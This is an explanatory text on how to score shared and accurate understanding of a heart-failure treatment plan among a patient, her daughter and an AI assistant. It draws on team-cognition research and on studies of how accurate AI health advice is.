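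The software can also check whether one person's ratings make sense together. If someone relates salt and the water tablet to the other concepts in much the same way, she should also rate the two as related to each other. Coherence measures how well a set of ratings follows this pattern. According to the manual, a value below about 0.20 may mean the person couldn't do the task or didn't take it seriously. With six concepts, each comparison uses only four ratings, so low coherence is a reason to ask the mother whether she was tired, not a reason to discard her answers.

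### Correlation and distance

Correlation is the usual way to compare two sets of ratings directly. It ranges from −1 to 1 and measures whether the ratings rise and fall together. Euclidean distance measures how far apart the ratings are. It is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two people's ratings across all pairs of concepts.

If the mother rates three pairs at 1, 2 and 3 and her daughter rates them at 5, 6 and 7, the correlation is a perfect 1, because both sets rise in equal steps. But the distance between their ratings is √(4² + 4² + 4²) = 6.9, out of a maximum of 10.4 for three ratings on a seven-point scale. Conversely, ratings of 4, 4 and 5 are only 1.4 away from ratings of 5, 4 and 4, but their correlation is −0.5. If the mother gives every pair a 6, the correlation can't be calculated.

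Correlation is useful when people use a scale differently, since some rarely choose the top number. But the level of the ratings can matter as well as their pattern. If the three questions were about how necessary it is to call the nurse in three situations, a mother who answered 1, 2 and 3 might never call, while her daughter would expect a call every time. For questions about actions, the nurse should look at both figures.

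Bedwell (2019), in *Adaptive Team Performance*, shows that the choice between correlation and distance can change a study's result. In the experiment, 60 teams of two or three students staffed a simulated emergency waiting room, and some teams lost or exchanged a member halfway through. Bedwell calculated both measures for each team. Since a high correlation and a low distance both mean similar ratings, the two measures should have had a correlation near −1. It was −0.51 for ratings of the task and only −0.18 for ratings of how the team worked together. Teams that had lost a member were further apart on teamwork than intact pairs when measured by distance, but there was no significant difference when measured by correlation.

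Pathfinder scores and correlations agree much better. Lim and Klein calculated both for 74 pairs of soldiers, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.88. The two methods rank the pairs in roughly the same order, but their scores are not interchangeable. For example, one pair scored 0.43 with Pathfinder and 0.69 with correlation.

### When all three answer one question

For a single rating, the nurse may want to know whether all three parties agree. Within-group agreement compares the spread of their ratings with the spread that random answers would produce:

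agreement = 1 − (observed variance / variance of random answers)

If every point on a scale with A points is equally likely, the variance of random answers is (A² − 1) / 12. That is 4 on a seven-point scale and 6.7 on the nine-point scale from −4 to 4. Suppose the three parties give ratings of 7, 6 and 5 on the seven-point scale for how strongly swollen ankles are related to a call to the nurse. The mean is 6 and the variance is (1 + 0 + 1) / 2 = 1. Agreement is one minus the ratio of this variance to the random variance, or 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

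If the ratings are 7, 3 and 2, the variance is 7 and agreement is −0.75. O'Neill (2017), in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners*, notes that the index's inventors advised replacing negative values with 0, which loses information. A negative value can mean that the group is divided, as it is here, where the mother disagrees with the daughter and the assistant.

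Many researchers treat 0.70 as the minimum for good agreement. According to O'Neill, that cutoff came from little more than a phone call in 1987. The index also tends to be high when the average rating is near either end of the scale, because there is less room for ratings to differ. One alternative corrects for this but needs at least six raters when the scale has seven points, so it can't be used for a family of two and an assistant.

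The version of the index that covers several questions at once can make weak agreement look strong. If the parties' ratings of 15 pairs vary three-quarters as much as random answers, agreement on a single pair averages 0.25, but the formula for all 15 together gives 15 × 0.25 / (15 × 0.25 + 0.75) = 0.83. The average deviation is easier to interpret because it is how many points the ratings lie from their mean, on average. It is 0.67 for ratings of 7, 6 and 5, and 2 for ratings of 7, 3 and 2.

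Sorted cards and answers about situations don't need these formulas. *Checklist- and algorithm-based simulation training* (2026), a trial with hospital trauma teams, gives two team members a point each time they name the same person as responsible for a task, then divides their points by the highest possible total. If the mother and the daughter put five of the eight cards in the same piles, they score 5/8, or 0.63. Kappa can correct this for chance, but the three cards they sorted differently are more useful to the nurse than either number.

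### Whether the overlap could be chance

Two people who drew five links at random would still share some of them. There are 15 possible links, so the probability that they share exactly k is

C(5, k) × C(10, 5 − k) / C(15, 5)

where C(n, k) is again the number of ways to choose k things from n.

| Shared links | Score | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.4% |
| 1 | 0.11 | 35.0% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 40.0% |
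| 3 | 0.43 | 15.0% |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1.7% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.03% |

Random lists score 0.21 on average and reach 0.43 or more about one time in six, so the mother's scores with her daughter and with the assistant are weak evidence that she shares anything with either. The score of 0.67 between the daughter and the assistant is more convincing, because random lists score that high only about one time in 59. But the nurse has made three comparisons, and the chance that at least one would reach 0.67 by luck is about 5%, so six concepts are too few for a firm conclusion.

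Using more concepts would make it easier to tell agreement from chance. With ten concepts and nine links each, two people who shared 5 of 13 distinct links would score only 0.38, but random lists would score that high less than one time in 100. Adding concepts would take more time, although drawing nine lines would still take much less time than rating all 45 pairs.

Scores from studies with different numbers of concepts are not comparable, because the score expected by chance changes with the number of concepts. Lim and Klein's 71 teams of soldiers rated 14 statements and averaged 0.20 for taskwork. Chance would have given them about 0.08 if each soldier's network had contained the minimum of 13 links, and more if the networks had contained more links. For this family, 0.20 would be no better than chance. The three army captains who served as experts averaged 0.71 with one another on the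 same statements, which shows that much higher scores were possible.

The calculation above assumes that everyone draws a fixed number of links. If people can draw as many as they like, Chung and colleagues' method may be more suitable, because it treats each link as present or absent with some probability. When both parties draw a third of the possible links, the expected score under this method is 0.20, which is almost the same. Chung and colleagues warn that probabilities from the fixed-number method can be inaccurate under their assumptions, but here the nurse asked for exactly five links.

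Scoring above chance is also weak evidence of shared understanding, because nobody draws links at random. The daughter and the assistant might both link salt to weight only because they have read general advice about heart failure. A stricter test would compare the daughter's links with those of an assistant that hasn't seen the clinic's letter. If that assistant agrees with her just as well, the score of 0.67 is little evidence that she and the original assistant understand this particular plan alike.

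The 15 ratings need a different test because they are not independent. Each concept appears in five pairs, so if the mother thinks that ibuprofen has nothing to do with her heart, her five ratings involving ibuprofen will all be low. An ordinary significance test would treat these as five separate pieces of evidence. The quadratic assignment procedure, or QAP, avoids this by shuffling the concepts while leaving each person's pattern of ratings intact. Shi and Ding (2024) set out the steps in *Asymptotic theory for the quadratic assignment procedure*.

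1. Put each person's ratings in a grid with the concepts along the top and down the side, and calculate the correlation between the two grids.
2. Shuffle the concept names on one grid, in the same way along the top and down the side. The ratings that belonged to ibuprofen might now all belong to salt.
3. Calculate the correlation again, and repeat this for every possible order of the names, or for a few thousand random ones if there are too many.
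4. Count how often the shuffled grids correlate at least as strongly as the real ones.

Six concepts have 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 possible orders, so a computer can try them all. The test also works on the drawn links, coded as 1 for a link and 0 for no link. This gives correlations of 0.40 for each of the mother's pairs and 0.70 for the daughter and the assistant. The mother and her daughter share at least three links in 120 of the 720 orders, or one in six. The mother and the assistant share at least three in 114, and the daughter and the assistant share at least four in 12, or one in 60. These results are nearly the same as for random lists, so the shapes of the three networks make little difference here.

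Shi and Ding show that the usual form of QAP correctly tests whether two grids are entirely unrelated but, contrary to what many researchers assume, can give wrong results as a test of whether their correlation is zero. This is because two grids can be related and still have zero correlation. They recommend dividing the correlation by an estimate of its standard error before shuffling. This makes the test valid for both purposes in large samples, but six concepts are a very small sample.

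### What unstable answers do to the score

If the assistant's ratings change from one run to the next, they will correlate less well with the daughter's, even if its answers on average are close to hers. Psychologists have the same problem with people, whose answers also vary from day to day. Charles Spearman published the standard correction in 1904:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability 1 × reliability 2)

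Reliability here is the correlation between two sets of answers from the same party. Run-to-run consistency is a different measure and can't be used in this formula. Suppose two runs of the assistant's 15 ratings correlate at 0.60, and the daughter's ratings on two occasions correlate at 0.80. If the correlation between the daughter and the assistant is 0.45, the corrected value is 0.45 / √(0.60 × 0.80) = 0.65. With these reliabilities, the observed correlation would be only about 0.69 even if their underlying views agreed perfectly.

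A correlation corrected for measurement error can be very inaccurate. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* (2023) reports a simulation in which the true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72. About a tenth of them were above 1, the highest possible correlation. Moss (2026) adds in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* that the usual confidence interval is too narrow because it treats the reliabilities as known exactly. For an observed correlation of 0.60 among 100 people, using two five-question scales, each with a reliability of 0.50, the usual interval runs from 0.95 to 1, while Moss's runs from 0.84 to 1.

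The family's figures are far less certain than that. With 15 ratings, even the usual interval around 0.65 would run from about 0.05 to 1, and its formula assumes the ratings are independent, which they aren't. The daughter's reliability would also be a guess unless she rated everything twice.

A more basic objection to the correction is that the family never sees the assistant's average answer. The corrected value of 0.65 estimates how well the daughter would agree with the assistant if neither one's answers varied from one time to the next. But when the mother asks about her ankles, she gets one answer and may act on it, so the uncorrected 0.45 better describes how well the daughter's understanding matches what the assistant will say.

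Much of the daughter's inconsistency, by contrast, probably comes from the questionnaire. She might rate salt and weight at 5 one day and 6 the next without cooking any differently. Correcting for her reliability alone may therefore make sense, and gives 0.45 / √0.80 = 0.50. The full correction is still useful to researchers who want to know whether the gap between the daughter and the assistant comes from different content or from unstable answers.

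Instability can also change whether the assistant's links match the daughter's or the mother's more closely. Suppose the assistant links swollen ankles to the water tablet in 14 of the 20 runs and to the call to the nurse in the other six, while its other four links stay the same. In the 14 runs it scores 0.67 with the daughter and 0.43 with the mother. In the other six, those scores are reversed. The list of its most common links gives only the first pair of scores, and the averages over all 20 runs, 0.60 and 0.50, don't match the scores from any single run. The nurse should therefore score each run separately and report how often each pair of scores occurred.

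Reporting how well each party agrees with itself also helps. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* uses the consistency of people's own judgements as an upper bound when comparing those judgements with a model's. For this family, the daughter's score of 0.45 with the assistant would appear next to the assistant's score of 0.60 with itself. A reader could then see that the assistant's answers vary considerably from run to run, without relying on a corrected figure that might be very inaccurate.

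## Scoring accuracy and finding errors that several parties share

The daughter and the assistant agree with each other more than either agrees with the mother, but a convergence score can't show who is right. To find out, the nurse needs a reference model, in this case a list of the five links that someone who understood the mother's plan would draw. She can then compare each party's links with that list, using the same formula as before. Deciding which links belong on the list is harder than calculating the scores.

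### Who decides what is correct

The clinic's written plan is the natural place to start, because it applies to this patient and settles matters such as the dose and the two-kilogram rule. But it leaves out most of the reasons that connect its instructions. For example, it may include the instruction to avoid ibuprofen but not how the drug could affect the mother's ankles. It can also go out of date, like the printed list that the other family used to fill the pill box.

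A clinician who knows the mother can supply the missing connections and any recent changes. Suppose her nurse writes down these five links:

- morning weight – call to the nurse
- swollen ankles – call to the nurse
- water tablet – morning weight
- salt – morning weight
- ibuprofen – swollen ankles

A colleague's list is the same, except that it links salt to swollen ankles instead of morning weight. Both nurses are right, because salt makes the body hold water, which raises weight and swells the ankles. But the scores depend a good deal on whose list is the reference.

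| Party | Score against the nurse's list | Score against the colleague's list |
|---|---|---|
| Mother | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Daughter | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Assistant | 0.67 | 0.43 |

The two nurses score only 0.67 with each other, so a party who scores 0.67 against one of them hasn't necessarily misunderstood anything.

Asking a panel reveals such differences, but somebody then has to decide how to handle them. Lim and Klein averaged the ratings of their three army captains. Santos, Passos and Uitdewilligen (2016), in *When shared cognition leads to closed minds*, studied teams in a business game and averaged the ratings of 12 previous winners. Averaging works when experts differ only by degree. If one nurse lets her patients take an extra tablet when their ankles swell and another tells hers to ring, the average is a mixture that neither would recommend.

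Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, used a better method for a mix of questions, where some have one correct answer and others have several. They needed correct answers for ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Three doctors revised the scenarios until they all agreed on the best course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed conditions that might explain the symptoms, and the researchers accepted any condition on the combined list. The nurses could similarly require a single answer on when to call and on who may change the dose, but accept either link for salt.

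Mathieu and colleagues also allowed for more than one good model in *Scaling the quality of teammates' mental models* (2005). According to Lim and Klein, they measured several experts whose models differed and used the results to score the "quality" of teammates' models instead of their accuracy. This approach rests on equifinality, the idea that different routes can lead to an equally good result. A simple version for the family would score each party against every acceptable list and keep the highest score, which gives the mother 1.00, the assistant 0.67 and the daughter 0.43. Every list must still fit the mother's own plan. A nurse whose other patients adjust their own tablets might include that rule out of habit, and the family's most dangerous mistake would then count as correct.

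The nurse must never take the reference list from the assistant she is testing. If she did, the assistant would score 1.00, the daughter 0.67 and the mother 0.43, which would put the mother last even though she ties for first against the nurse's own list. This could happen by accident if a busy nurse had the same product summarise the plan and copied the summary. A rival product is not a safe substitute, because it may make the same mistakes. It also helps to finish the list before reading anyone's answers, because a persuasive answer could influence it.

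### Questions that only the patient can answer

Some questions about a treatment plan have no clinical answer. The water tablet sends the mother to the toilet several times in the hours after she takes it, so she might want to take it late on Sundays to be able to sit through church. The nurse can judge whether a late tablet is safe, but not whether the mother should care about church. For questions about goals and acceptable burdens, the mother's own answer is therefore the reference, and the nurse's answer is scored against it like any other party's.

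In *Patient-Centered Measures of Goal Concordance in Geriatrics and Palliative Care*, Chua, Berler and colleagues (2025) reviewed 63 studies of whether care matched patients' goals. They found 67 measures, 44 of them distinct, and no accepted gold standard. Caregivers answered at least part of about half the measures. The review included these only if the caregivers judged the care by the patient's goals, not their own. That rule would suit this family too, since a worried daughter may want her mother to avoid hospital no matter what, while the mother may have other priorities.

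In 40 of the 67 measures, someone named an outcome the patient wanted, such as being comfortable, and someone later rated how far the patient had achieved it. In another 13, no one asked what the goals were. In most of these, people only rated whether the care had matched the goals, which is close to measuring perceived agreement.

None of these measures would tell the nurse whether the daughter knows what her mother wants, because the review left out studies that compared patients' goals with their caregivers'. The mother might get to church every Sunday without the daughter realising how much it mattered to her. But the review's studies still offer useful ways of asking about goals. Patients often described their goals in their own words, and some ranked them. The nurse could ask the mother what matters most to her and which part of the plan is hardest to live with, then ask the daughter,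 the assistant and a colleague to guess her answers. She should keep these scores separate from the scores for the plan. Otherwise an assistant could get a high total by answering every question about the plan's rules correctly, even if it had never been told about church.

### Scoring the family's links

The table below compares the three parties with the nurse's list. It also shows the weight the nurse gave each link, based on the harm a mistake could cause: 5 if it could put the mother in hospital within days, 3 if serious harm is less likely or slower, and 1 if it would matter little.

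| Link | Reference | Mother | Daughter | Assistant | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning weight – call to the nurse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Swollen ankles – call to the nurse | Yes | Yes | No | No | 5 |
| Ibuprofen – swollen ankles | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
| Water tablet – morning weight | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Salt – morning weight | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Salt – swollen ankles | No | Yes | Yes | No | 1 |
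| Water tablet – swollen ankles | No | No | Yes | Yes | 5 |

The link between the water tablet and swollen ankles needs explaining, because the tablet does reduce swelling. Suppose the nurse asks the daughter and the assistant what they mean by the link, and both say that swollen ankles are a reason to take an extra tablet. The mother's plan forbids this. An extra tablet could leave her dehydrated and faint, and it might reduce the swelling just enough that nobody rings the clinic.

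Without the weights, the mother and the assistant each share four of six distinct links with the reference and score 0.67, while the daughter shares three of seven and scores 0.43. The mother and the assistant therefore appear to understand the plan equally well, although the assistant's errors are more serious. The mother's only error is that she connected salt to her ankles instead of her weight, and the nurse's colleague would have accepted that link. The assistant recommends an extra tablet and leaves out the call.

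Going by the majority would be worse. Two of the three parties link swollen ankles to the tablet and only one links them to the nurse, so the majority's list would include the dangerous rule and leave out the safe one. That list would have six links and score 4/7, or 0.57, lower than the mother's own score. Voting works best when people make their mistakes independently, but the daughter gets some of her information from the assistant and may repeat its mistakes.

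Weighting the links by harm separates the mother from the assistant:

weighted accuracy = total weight of the shared links / total weight of all distinct links

The links that the mother shares with the reference weigh 5 + 5 + 3 + 1 = 14. The two salt links on which she and the reference differ add 2 to the total, so she scores 14/16.

| Party | Unweighted accuracy | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
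| Mother | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Assistant | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Daughter | 0.43 | 0.33 |

The weights are a matter of judgement, so the nurse should set them in advance and check whether different ones would change the result. If she gave every link with a weight of 3 or 5 a weight of 2 and left the others at 1, the scores would be 0.78, 0.60 and 0.36, and their order would stay the same.

However, in any total score, correct answers can offset a dangerous one. An assistant could raise its score by learning more about salt while still recommending the extra tablet. The nurse should therefore report each link with a weight of 5 separately, whatever the total.

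All these scores assume that the mother correctly understands the link she drew between ibuprofen and swollen ankles. If she thinks ibuprofen relieves the swelling, her link doesn't match the reference, and her accuracy falls from 0.67 to 0.43, or from 0.88 to 0.58 with the weights. She would still be the only one who knows to ring about her ankles, but she might take ibuprofen while she waits for an answer.

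### Mistakes that two parties share

To find shared errors, the nurse lists where each party departs from the reference and looks for entries that appear more than once.

| Party | Links added | Links left out |
|---|---|---|
| Mother | Salt – swollen ankles | Salt – morning weight |
| Daughter | Salt – swollen ankles; water tablet – swollen ankles | Ibuprofen – swollen ankles; swollen ankles – call to the nurse |
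| Assistant | Water tablet – swollen ankles | Swollen ankles – call to the nurse |

The daughter has made both of the assistant's mistakes, which would be fairly unlikely by chance. She drew two of the ten possible links that are not in the reference, so a wrong link picked at random would match one of hers 20% of the time. She left out two of the five reference links, so a random omission would match one of hers 40% of the time. The chance of both is 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%. But two parties can make the same mistake independently. Taking an extra tablet is a natural idea, and some clinics do tell their patients to take one. The nurse can check the daughter's conversations with the assistant to see who mentioned the extra tablet first.

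Parties who share an error can also overrule the person who is right. Suppose the mother's ankles swell and she wants to ring the clinic. Her daughter thinks an extra tablet would be enough and asks the assistant, which agrees. The mother may well give in, because she now has two opinions against hers, one of them from a program that seems knowledgeable about medicine.

The nurse can sort the results for each pair of parties into four combinations.

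| Convergence | Accuracy | Example | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Mother and daughter would both ring about a sudden weight gain | No correction; ask again when the plan changes |
| Low | High | One links salt to weight, the other to ankles | No correction, unless they need to agree on a routine |
| High | Low | Daughter and assistant would both choose an extra tablet | A clinician to correct both and look for a common source |
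| Low | Low | Mother thinks ibuprofen helps her ankles; daughter thinks it has no effect on them | Going back over that part of the plan with both |

Often only one of the two is right, as when the mother would ring and the daughter would reach for the tablets. Averaging their accuracy would hide this, so the nurse should score each person separately. The nurse then needs to correct the daughter and tell the mother she was right.

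If there is only one reference list, two highly accurate parties can't differ much from each other. Under this formula, two parties who each score 0.80 against the reference must score at least 0.60 with each other. Low convergence is therefore a useful warning that somebody may be wrong. However, two parties can match each other perfectly while both scoring 0 for accuracy, so high convergence doesn't prove that anyone is right.

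Santos and colleagues found evidence that a shared error can discourage people from discussing their work. In their study, 68 teams of employees and students ran simulated companies for five weeks. In the third week, members rated how closely four statements about the timing of their work were related. A week later, they rated how much their team asked questions, considered different views and talked about errors. Among teams with inaccurate models, those whose members agreed more reported less of this discussion, but agreement made no significant difference among teams with accurate models.

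This fits the idea that people who disagree are more likely to notice that something is wrong. The evidence is limited because each person rated only six pairs of statements and the teams judged their own discussions. The teams that reported more discussion also did not end with a higher share price. A family might behave differently from a team in a competition, but the daughter and the assistant clearly have no disagreement that would prompt either to check.

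### Whether accuracy or agreement counts for more

Lim and Klein compared how well accuracy and similarity predict performance in 71 combat teams of new conscripts in Singapore. Ten weeks after joining their teams, the soldiers rated all 91 pairs of 14 statements about taskwork and another 91 pairs about teamwork. The captains agreed with one another less about teamwork (0.59) than about taskwork (0.71). Three weeks later, each team spent a day in the jungle carrying out six tasks, such as laying an ambush and evacuating casualties, while assessors rated its efficiency and the quality of its work.

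The soldiers' models were far from the captains'. Accuracy averaged 0.20 for taskwork and 0.18 for teamwork, and similarity between teammates averaged 0.20 for both. All four measures were related to performance.

| Measure | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|
| Taskwork accuracy | 0.42 |
| Taskwork similarity | 0.29 |
| Teamwork accuracy | 0.23 |
| Teamwork similarity | 0.21 |

Lim and Klein's study doesn't settle whether accuracy or similarity is the better predictor. For taskwork, accuracy seems better from the correlations alone, which would give it a standardised weight of 0.38 against 0.07 for similarity if both measures were in one equation. But the teams came from three battalions with different trainers and assessors. When Lim and Klein put both measures into one equation and adjusted for battalion, similarity had the larger weight, 0.32 against 0.19 for accuracy. The adjustment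 must have reversed the order. One battalion may have had more accurate teams and also higher marks, perhaps because of better training or more generous assessors.

Lim and Klein also expected similarity to help more when the teams' models were accurate, but they found no such interaction. This was not a strong test, because accuracy varied little between teams, so there were probably no highly accurate teams to compare with the rest.

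In two laboratory studies, accuracy predicted performance better than similarity did. Edwards, Day and colleagues (2006), in *Relationships Among Team Ability Composition, Team Mental Models, and Team Performance*, found this in 83 pairs of people trained on a complex task over two weeks. Resick, Mitchelson and colleagues (2010), in *Team Composition, Cognition, and Effectiveness*, had 67 teams of three carry out a simulated search and capture. Teams with more accurate models achieved more of their goals. Similarity was linked to higher viability, a team's capacity to keep working together, but not to achieving more goals.

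Mathieu and colleagues found that the quality of a team's models did not predict performance by itself, but teams did best when their members shared a high-quality model of teamwork. In the SimCity experiment, by contrast, accuracy mattered most when teammates' models differed. The studies used different tasks and different ways of scoring experts, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the conflicting results.

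Measuring accuracy in a treatment plan is worthwhile regardless of these correlations, because taking the wrong dose can harm the mother even if the family works together smoothly.

### How often AI assistants give wrong health advice

The assistant's mistakes in the example are invented, but real assistants also make mistakes about chronic diseases. How often they do so depends heavily on the question, the model and the information the model has. *Application of Large Language Models in Chronic Disease Care* (Zhang, Huai and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies. One tested patient education about coeliac disease and found misinformation rates between 13% and 24% for ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.0. In another, GPT-4 summarised readings from glucose monitors and was perfect on nine of ten numerical measures.

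In a hepatitis C study from the same review, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy rose from 36.6% to 91.7% when it could look up relevant documents before answering. This is a good reason to give the assistant the clinic's letter, but Zeng and colleagues found that a model can recognise a change in medical advice without fully applying it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the evidence is about how useful the models are in controlled tests, and much less is about their safety or how well they fit into ordinary care.

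Medication seems to be a weak point. In *Between Knowledge and Care*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 784 questions that people with type 2 diabetes in China had asked AI tools. Seven doctors, five of them endocrinologists, chose 66 of these questions and rated four models' answers to them. Each answer could earn up to 120 points, with 30 for accuracy, 30 for safety and the rest for clarity, completeness and practical advice.

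| Model | Average score out of 120 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 103.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.5 |
| ERNIE Bot 4.5 | 88.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 86.5 |

The four models averaged 99 points on factual questions, but 88 on guidance for taking medication and 91 on interpreting it. The doctors complained that some answers told patients to consult a doctor about a dose without explaining why, and that some models failed to distinguish tablets from injections.

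These totals have the same weakness as the family's unweighted scores. An answer that scored zero for safety could still get 90 points, which is above the average for two of the models. The averages therefore can't show how many answers were dangerous.

Current models are considerably better than most of those in these studies, and Zeng and colleagues found that the great majority of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were clinically correct. But even a model that answers complete questions well may not give a patient good advice.

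Bean and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine being the patient in one or two of ten medical scenarios, decide what to do, and name the conditions they had considered. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used their usual methods, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. Their choices of action were no better than the control group's, and they were less likely to name a relevant condition.

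Information was lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Across all the conversations, the models named a relevant condition 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the model, but users often left it out of their final answers. The models' replies also changed with small differences in wording. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

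The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were acting out a scenario, without real symptoms or a long-standing treatment plan. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models would help real users or only widen the gap. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) uses the experiment to argue that models lack the ability to reason about what a patient hasn't told them, rather than medical knowledge. The mother's message about her knee and her puffy feet is a small example.

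The format of a test can also affect how many failures it finds, according to *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), a reply to Ramaswamy and colleagues' test of ChatGPT Health. The nurse should therefore score the questionnaire and the realistic messages separately against the reference. She also shouldn't have another AI play the mother. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the real people did, and their results poorly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult.

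### Whether people notice the mistakes

The patients with diabetes in Meng and colleagues' study generally trusted their doctors over AI, and one said that in a conflict "I will always follow the doctor". But that rule only protects people from wrong AI advice if they know there is a conflict, and the daughter has no reason to think the nurse would object to an extra tablet.

Patients also find it hard to judge an answer by reading it. *What's the Difference?* (2026) notes that they aren't trained to interpret symptoms or weigh one diagnosis against another, so they have little to check the advice against. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five doctors rated answers by ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions phrased as patients might ask them. The doctors saw clear differences between the models, but the laypeople rated all three favourably. The ChatGPT answers that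 doctors considered more accurate and complete also tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. The group was small and the laypeople were about 25 on average, so older patients might judge differently. Still, the daughter's satisfaction with an answer is not good evidence that it is right.

People reject some of an AI's wrong advice, but they also reject some of its good advice. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI gave wrong advice a quarter of the time. Participants overrode the wrong advice in 44% of cases under one way of presenting it and in 35% under another. With the first presentation, they also rejected more of the correct advice (32% against 23%). The presentation changed how much people trusted the AI, but it did not help them tell when the AI was wrong. Simply warning the daughter to be sceptical might similarly lead her to ignore the assistant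 when it correctly tells her to ring about a weight gain.

Medical training does not remove the problem. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors made 736 decisions about skin conditions with a language model's help, without being told that some of its answers or citations were wrong. The doctors became more accurate overall, but they also relied on the model when they shouldn't have. A nurse who sees an assistant's answer while writing the reference model could make the same mistake.

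## Whether the scores predict good teamwork and good care

A nurse who spends a morning questioning a family and scoring the answers needs some reason to think that a low score predicts problems. The evidence that it does is fairly good for work teams. Researchers have measured agreement in hospital teams but seldom checked how it affected patients. There are few studies of teams with an AI member, and most took place in laboratories.

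### Work teams

*The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* reports a flight simulator study of 56 two-person teams of undergraduates. Working alone, each student rated pairs of concepts, and a network algorithm turned the ratings into a convergence score. Teams with more similar models of either the task or the team later worked together better and performed better. Because the scores came first, the later results can't have caused them, but whatever made a team good at the game could still have caused both the similar models and the better results.

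The study also tested how having similar mental models helps teams. Similar models may improve team process, such as planning and backing each other up, which then improves performance. Statisticians call this mediation. The mediation is full if convergence, meaning how similar the models are, does not improve predictions of performance once process is known. Suppose convergence correlates at 0.40 with process, and process at 0.50 with performance. If the whole effect runs through process, convergence should correlate with performance at 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. A higher correlation would suggest that convergence is also related to performance in some other way.

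The flight simulator data fitted full mediation, in which agreement improves performance only by changing what teammates do. If the same is true at home, agreeing on the two-kilogram rule helps the mother and daughter only when it leads the daughter to ask about the morning weight or one of them to make a phone call.

A study of 56 pairs is weak evidence for full mediation. The margin of error around a correlation near zero is about 0.26 in either direction, so the study could easily have missed a modest direct effect.

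DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus pooled 231 correlations from 65 studies of team cognition, which includes both shared mental models and transactive memory (knowing who knows what). In 2017, they and three colleagues expanded the collection to 128 studies and 4,943 teams. The correlations below come from that update and are corrected for measurement error. The numbers in brackets show how many correlations were pooled.

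| Type of team cognition | Correlation with process | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.38 (44) | 0.35 (107) |
| Similar or accurate models | 0.32 (31) | 0.39 (55) |
| Different knowledge that fits together | 0.44 (14) | 0.29 (62) |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between teams that it accounts for. In the 2010 analysis, team cognition accounted for about 18% of the differences in process and 14% of those in performance. The updated figures are 14% and 12%, so the link is slightly weaker but remains.

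One result changed in the update. In 2010, complementary knowledge predicted both process and performance better than similar or accurate models did. It still predicts process better, but similar or accurate models now predict performance better. That is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to score a family's models, but the row combines similarity and accuracy, so we can't tell from it which one the nurse should rely on.

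A correlation of this size is useful for comparing groups of teams but is a poor basis for judging a single team. The correlation between shared mental models and performance is 0.33 before correcting for measurement error, and that correction can't be applied to one family's score. Suppose a researcher split teams into a better and a worse half on each measure. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 61% of the teams with better models would be in the better-performing half, compared with 39% of the other teams. A nurse who predicted poor performance for every family with a model score in the lower half would therefore be wrong about two times in five.

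The correlations also vary widely around the pooled figure. Most of the estimated true correlations between mental models and performance lie between 0.19 and 0.60. In the 2010 analysis, the strength of the link depended on the type of team and how much its members relied on one another. The 107 performance correlations add up to 7,775 teams, but the collection contains only 4,943, so some teams must be counted more than once. This makes the averages less certain than their confidence intervals suggest.

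Thinking alike and working together probably influence each other. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus cite a review which found that people who work together repeatedly come to think alike, and that thinking alike then guides how they work. They also expected shared mental models to be more strongly linked to performance when someone had rated that performance by judgement, because a rater may be responding partly to signs that the team knows what it is doing. Similarly, if a nurse scores a family and later rates how well they are managing, her memory of the scores may influence the rating. It would be safer to count something she doesn't judge, such as the days between a sudden weight gain and the phone call.

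### Surgical and trauma teams

Hospital teams deal with illness, but they have professional training and their patient is often unconscious. *Assessing the similarity of mental models of operating room team members* covered 20 teams in Auckland, each with two surgeons, two nurses, an anaesthetist and an anaesthetic technician. Before each of two simulated abdominal operations, all six members used separate computers to put 20 tasks in order and mark which group (surgery, nursing or anaesthesia) was mainly responsible for each. This took about 12 minutes on average, so a busy clinic could manage something similar.

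Teammates' answers were 87% similar for the order of the tasks and 70% similar for responsibility, but these scores are not directly comparable because random answers would score higher on order. The order score is one minus a fraction, which is the distance between two people's positions for a task divided by the largest possible distance, 19 places. Two people who shuffled the cards at random would put a task 6.65 places apart on average and score 65%. For responsibility, two people choosing at random among three groups would match 33% of the time. The teams were therefore about 63% of the way from chance to perfect agreement on order, and about 55% of the way on responsibility.

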